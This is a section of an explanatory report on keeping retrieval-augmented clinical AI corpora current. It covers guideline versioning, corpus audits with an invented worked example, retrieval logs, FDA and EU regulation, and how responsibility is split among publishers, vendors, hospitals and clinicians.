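Guideline bodies know when they replace a recommendation, so they can best supply dates and links. Most still publish for human readers. *Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations* notes that recommendations are available only as narrative text, which the developers of the hospital monitoring system it describes had to convert themselves. NICE, however, lets software download its guidelines directly. Lewis and colleagues obtained theirs this way on 16 July 2025, but their copy won't include later changes unless someone downloads the guidelines again.

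Two projects are developing a standard format for guidelines by extending Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a widely used standard for exchanging health data. According to *State-of-the-Art Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)–Based Data Model and Structure Implementations*, EBMonFHIR covers the justification for a recommendation and CPG-on-FHIR covers its implementation. HEvKA, a collaboration with members from universities, companies and government, maintains EBMonFHIR. *Making Science Computable Using Evidence-Based Medicine on Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources* reports that four of EBMonFHIR's five components had reached maturity level 1 and the fifth was at level 0, the lowest.

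Converting guidelines into computable formats is slow. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* found 26 studies on the task, one of which compared six competing formats. Shivers, Amlung and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing narrative clinical guidance with computer-readable artifacts*, worked on FHIR versions of WHO recommendations and concluded that the conversion requires clinical expertise and that clinicians must validate the result before use.

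Language models can do some of the conversion. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) reports that a model correctly translated most recommendations in two cancer guidelines. The resulting rules had an F1 score of 82.5% on 20 pancreatic cancer cases, which is promising for a first draft but too low for unsupervised use.

Most of these projects turn medical advice into rules that software can apply to a patient, which is harder than recording provenance. A retrieval system mainly needs to know which recommendations are in force, for whom and where. A guideline body could publish that information as a table long before it converted any advice into rules. Someone would still have to compile the table, though, and Alper (2024), in *Making guidelines computable*, points out that developing guidelines already takes a lot of work. Alper, who runs a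 company in this field, argues that automating tasks such as linking to supporting information would reduce that work.

Living guidelines make the table more useful but harder to maintain. Their publishers revise individual recommendations as evidence arrives, so a single end date for the whole document would soon be wrong. For example, each of NICE's short-lived COVID-19 recommendations would have needed its own dates.

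### Missing dates and partial replacements

Checking what a document means takes much more work than recording where it came from. Pharmdata's archive has more than 16,000 documents, but its curators had accepted only 37 structured summaries of what the documents state, covering five medicines. Masimov and colleagues compared tables, figures and boxes from their four guidelines with the originals by hand.

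Developers can ask a language model to fill in missing fields, which saves time but introduces new errors. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a model that extracts each guideline's subject, intended patients and publication date. If two guidelines appear to match, the developers keep only the newer one. A rule like this could replace a 2022 guideline on treating asthma in adults with a 2024 guideline on diagnosing it, because both concern the same disease and patients.

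The country field is just as easy to get wrong. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to name the country that released a guideline, and to choose the primary one if the text mentions several. A single country is not enough for the DVO's osteoporosis guideline, which covers several German-speaking countries. The field also needs a value for international advice. Kim and colleagues drew their guideline passages from nine sources, including NICE, the CDC, Canadian bodies and the WHO. A Canadian hospital that kept only passages marked "Canada" would lose the WHO's advice.

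Leaving an unknown field blank is safer than guessing, because wrong dates harmed the results of Ahmed and colleagues' re-ranker far more than missing dates did. A blank can also prompt someone to check.

Some guideline bodies publish short updates that change a few recommendations and leave the rest of the earlier document in force. If the developer marks the whole earlier document as replaced, the filter discards valid advice, but if the developer leaves it unmarked, the withdrawn advice remains. The developer can avoid both errors by keeping a separate record for each recommendation, but must then match old and new recommendations one by one. ChronoEvo contains between five and six changes for each pair of editions, so this work is manageable for a hospital with a few dozen guidelines.

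### Old evidence and borrowed authority

An old document may still be the best one. The COURAGE trial of stents dates from 2007, so a filter based on age would remove it, but a filter based on replacement would keep it because no later edition will ever replace it. A newer document can also be worse. The CDC's earlier statement on vaccines and autism was better supported than the one that replaced it, yet a correct record would still mark it as replaced. One remedy is to add a field that gives the reason for each change and links to any new evidence, so that a reviewer can see when there is none.

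A detailed record can also make a weak answer look stronger. Di Bello and Angioni (2026), in *Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence*, argue that citations and a professional design increase doctors' trust in a system without making it more accurate. They use the term "citation laundering" for a real citation that does not support the claim beside it. They offer no measurements, but their argument also applies to provenance records. A citation that lists the edition, country and grade of evidence looks as if someone has checked it, even if the cited passage does not support the sentence.

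Di Bello and Angioni advise doctors to open the original source and check the exact paragraph, the version and the patients it covers. The record can speed up part of this check. Of the 59 false claims in the ESC study, 22 misstated a recommendation's strength, direction, class or level of evidence, for example by changing "should be considered" to "is recommended." If software showed the original class and wording beside the answer, a doctor could spot that mistake without opening the guideline.

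## Auditing the corpus and assigning responsibility

A provenance record can contain mistakes, and it describes only the documents already in the corpus. A corpus audit checks those documents against outside sources and tests whether they answer users' questions.

### The steps of an audit

An audit could follow this order:

1. List every document with its publisher, version and dates, and use fingerprints to find duplicates.
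2. Look up each guideline on its publisher's website to see whether a newer edition replaces all or part of it.
3. Match research papers against retraction databases, using identifiers because titles can vary between copies.
4. Check which country and which patients each document applies to.
5. Search for contradictions, and have a clinician judge each one.
6. Test coverage with questions from real users.
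7. Retest after every change to the documents, the search or the model.

The coverage test comes after the clean-up because an outdated or foreign guideline can appear to answer a question. If auditors tested coverage first, they would count that question as covered and then create a gap by removing the guideline.

Version checks need exact dates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on software that advises clinicians, on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January with a version containing a minor correction. The FDA's web page for the guidance gives the date only as "January 2026," which fits both versions.

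Retractions can take years, so a paper that passes one retraction check may fail a later one. Labenbacher and colleagues' test suggests that developers should not leave this check to the model.

Contradictions are harder to find because the number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the corpus. A corpus of 110 documents has 5,995 pairs (110 × 109 / 2), and each document has many passages to compare. Software can narrow the search to passages that the retriever returns together for the same question, since those conflicts are the most likely to reach the model. A clinician still has to decide which apparent contradictions are real.

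The time between audits determines how long errors last. If publishers replace documents at random times, an outdated one stays in the corpus for an average of half the interval between audits, which is six months with annual audits and about two weeks with monthly ones. An annual audit would have been far too slow for NICE's short-lived COVID-19 drug recommendations.

### Testing coverage with real questions

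Developers who write their own test questions may choose ones they already know the documents answer. A random sample of users' questions, with patients' identifying details removed, is a fairer test.

When the system finds no answer, someone has to search the corpus by other means before calling it a coverage gap. With the transplant handbooks, much of the apparent gap was probably due to search or reading errors.

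Published results on how well a corpus covers test questions differ widely. The Oxford antibiotic guidelines did not cover some test questions, while the Zanzibar corpus had a relevant passage for almost every question in its test.

The number of questions limits what a coverage test can show. If a corpus contains the answers to 150 of 200 randomly chosen questions, its estimated coverage is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%. A subject that makes up 1% of questions has a 13% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200 (0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13), so auditors should add questions about rare but dangerous situations.

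### A worked example

In this invented example, a heart clinic in Leeds audits a corpus of 120 documents. No document has more than one problem:

| Check | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 5 files duplicate others | Remove 5 |
| Versions | 9 guidelines replaced in full, 2 in part | Replace 9, label 2 |
| Retractions | 1 retracted paper | Remove 1 |
| Country and patients | 6 American guidelines, 4 of which have a British equivalent in the corpus | Remove 4, label 2 |
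| Contradictions | 2 pairs of current documents disagree | Label 4 |
| Coverage | 30 of the unanswered questions concern three subjects | Add 4 |

The clinic removes ten documents from the search and adds four, which leaves 114. It keeps the retracted paper and old editions in an archive. The labels on the two partly replaced guidelines identify the withdrawn recommendations, so the rest of the advice stays available.

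The clinic runs the same 200 questions before and after adding the four documents. It counts an answer as correct only if a retrieved passage supports it:

| Number of questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 200 | 200 |
| The corpus contains the answer | 150 | 180 |
| The right passage reaches the model | 129 | 153 |
| The model answers correctly from it | 116 | 138 |

Before the additions, the share of correct answers was:

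(150 / 200) × (129 / 150) × (116 / 129) = 0.75 × 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.58

The three fractions measure the corpus, the search and the reading separately. Of the 84 failures, 50 were source errors, 21 were search errors and 13 were reading errors, so adding documents was the right first step.

Afterwards, 69% of the answers are correct, but search errors have risen from 21 to 27. The retriever finds the passage for 27 of the 30 newly covered questions. It also misses three passages it found before, because the new documents push them out of the top five. The overall improvement would hide those three failures, so the clinic has to compare the results question by question. If any of the three failures concerns a dangerous drug dose, the clinic should fix the search before releasing the update.

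The 69% is probably too optimistic, because the clinic chose the new documents to answer questions from this sample. A fresh set of questions would give a better estimate.

### Why retrieval logs matter

An audit finds current problems in the corpus, but the clinic also needs to know which earlier answers they affected. Suppose doctors asked 6,000 questions while the nine replaced guidelines were out of date. If the log shows that the model received passages from those guidelines for 84 questions, clinicians can review those 84 answers instead of all 6,000.

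A useful log records the question, the time, the corpus version, the retrieved passages and their ranks, and which passages reached the model. It also records the model's version, instructions and settings, and the final answer. These logs can contain patient information, so a hospital has to protect them and decide how long to keep them.

*CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a diabetes system with no corpus audit. The system combines Western medicine, traditional Chinese medicine and lifestyle advice. It searches 12 textbooks, eight guidelines and 183 case records, picks 20 candidate fragments, and passes the best five to the model.

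Thirty senior clinicians rated the system's advice on one complex case without knowing who or what had written it. They gave it an average of 4.47 out of 5 for following the evidence, compared with 3.60 to 4.00 for three general models and 3.97 and 4.17 for two doctors. They judged whether the advice seemed well supported but did not check individual citations.

Nobody can now check whether the retrieved evidence supported that advice, because Zhang and colleagues did not keep an adequate record of the ranked fragments and could not reconstruct them with enough certainty for an audit. They also did not keep the model's settings or the exact instructions for the system's three medical roles.

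The missing log also makes the benefit of retrieval harder to judge. The underlying model alone scored 3.37 for following the evidence, but that test removed retrieval, the separate medical roles and the final synthesis together. A log would have shown whether the five fragments contained the advice that the clinicians liked, although it would not have separated the effects of the three changes.

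The corpus description also gives no year for the American Diabetes Association's Standards of Care, which the association revises annually. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies archive the retrieval log for every query and have someone independently check that the sources are relevant and correct.

### What published evaluations leave out

The review of 157 health care studies by Zhao and colleagues gives no figure for how many checked whether their sources were current or covered users' questions. Its coding scheme has no separate category for either check. The nearest categories suggest that researchers seldom examine sources closely:

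| Check | Studies, of 157 |
|---|---|
| Tested retrieval separately | 47 (29.9%) |
| Checked whether citations were correct and supported the answer | 12 (7.6%) |
| Tested how the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 (5.7%) |

Even a study that passed all three checks could have used an outdated corpus.

Only three of the studies covered real-world use or monitoring after release, where errors could reach patients. One of the three tested retrieval separately, and none tested citations or the handling of conflicts.

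Zhao and colleagues suggest regular audits of retrieval, version tracking, incident logs and a way to return to an earlier version for systems in use. They present these as considerations drawn from the gaps in the research, and no one has validated them as a checklist. They also warn that two systems that appear similar can behave differently because their documents differ in unreported ways.

### What regulators require

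US law exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device. As the FDA interprets the law, the software has to meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records, studies or guidelines.
- It supports health professionals' decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
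- It lets them review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify their sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version. It also recommends that they explain the method in plain language, describe the data well enough for a doctor to judge whether it suits the patient, and point out missing patient information. The guidance is not legally binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

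One of the FDA's examples is a program that uses clinical studies to rank treatments for depression. The program counts as a device because users cannot see the full study reports and it does not identify the studies that best match the patient. A service that bases recommendations on abstracts alone could have the same problem.

The criterion does less to protect doctors from outdated sources. A doctor who sees "2021 edition" can open the guideline and confirm that it supports the answer without learning that a 2025 edition exists. Some of the FDA's examples refer to "current" guidelines and drug labels, but the guidance sets no schedule for updating them.

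A search tool that gives doctors cited answers could meet all four criteria, in which case the FDA would not review it as a device. Tools that make recommendations to patients do not qualify, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some of them. Tools for urgent decisions do not qualify either, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the sources. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical. The firm also criticises the guidance for not addressing AI.

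The FDA has begun to consider AI separately, and in August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no change in policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that sells regulatory services, describes ten areas that tests could cover. One is whether a device expresses false confidence about contested or outdated information, which the FDA's paper treats as a safety failure.

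According to Innolitics, the tests would apply to "the final user-facing device, as configured," not the language model alone. For a retrieval system, that should include the corpus. The paper also discusses retesting devices after changes and having clinicians review samples of real answers. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That approach would suit a corpus that changes every month, but patients could be harmed if the monitoring failed.

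RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It recommends that the FDA exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device, and warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

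European law has no equivalent exemption for software whose sources a doctor can review. Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, which normally requires assessment by an independent body. Software limited to storage or simple search generally falls outside the regulation. Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older EU directives. Those directives placed many advisory programs in the lowest class, where manufacturers certify their own products.

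The EU and Great Britain both require manufacturers to monitor devices after release. These duties are general, so each manufacturer has to decide how quickly to remove a replaced guideline. The EU's 2024 AI Act also requires automatic event logging in high-risk systems, but at the end of 2026 this did not yet apply to medical devices.

### Who should be responsible

In October 2026, health care providers urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Providers have an obvious interest in this outcome, but their argument is strong for a commercial corpus, because the vendor chooses the documents, controls the search and holds the logs, while a hospital may not be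 able to see a list of the documents.

Vendors can reply that they do not know every hospital's drug list or every patient's circumstances. Many also build on another company's language model, which can change without their consent. The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of letting model developers file confidential information with the agency. The company seeking approval for a device would still have to show that the device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

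Publishers are the first to know when they have replaced a guideline or retracted a paper, so it is reasonable to expect them to announce the change clearly and in a machine-readable form. Holding them responsible for every copy would be much harder to justify, because they often do not know who has downloaded their documents. Such responsibility could also discourage them from publishing guidelines openly.

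A hospital decides whether to buy a system, who may use it and which local documents to add. It can also test the system with its own doctors' questions, which a vendor cannot easily do. However, a small hospital may have no one with the time or skill to run an audit, and no hospital can check a corpus that the vendor keeps secret.

The case for holding clinicians responsible is that they know the patient and make the final decision. The fourth FDA criterion relies on this. But the FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions, which can lead people to follow bad advice or overlook something the software did not mention. A clinician can reasonably be expected to notice a warning that a guideline is out of date, but not that a document is missing from a corpus of millions.

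The American Medical Association (AMA) favours dividing responsibility for clinical AI and published a framework for doing so in late October (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and health care organisations, and holds each accountable for its own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA presents this as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation, though it also protects the association's members from carrying all the blame.

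Shared responsibility can leave each party expecting another to do the work. One way to avoid this is to assign each task to whoever can actually carry it out:

| Failure | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| A publisher replaces a guideline without marking the old edition | Publisher |
| A commercial corpus still contains a guideline months after its publisher announced a replacement | Vendor |
| A hospital uploads an old version of its own protocol | Hospital |
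| A doctor ignores a clear warning that the cited guideline no longer applies | Clinician |

This proposal divides the work, and a court could divide legal liability differently. The proposal also depends on evidence that one party may control, such as the vendor's retrieval logs. A hospital should therefore secure access to those logs in its contract before doctors start using the system.
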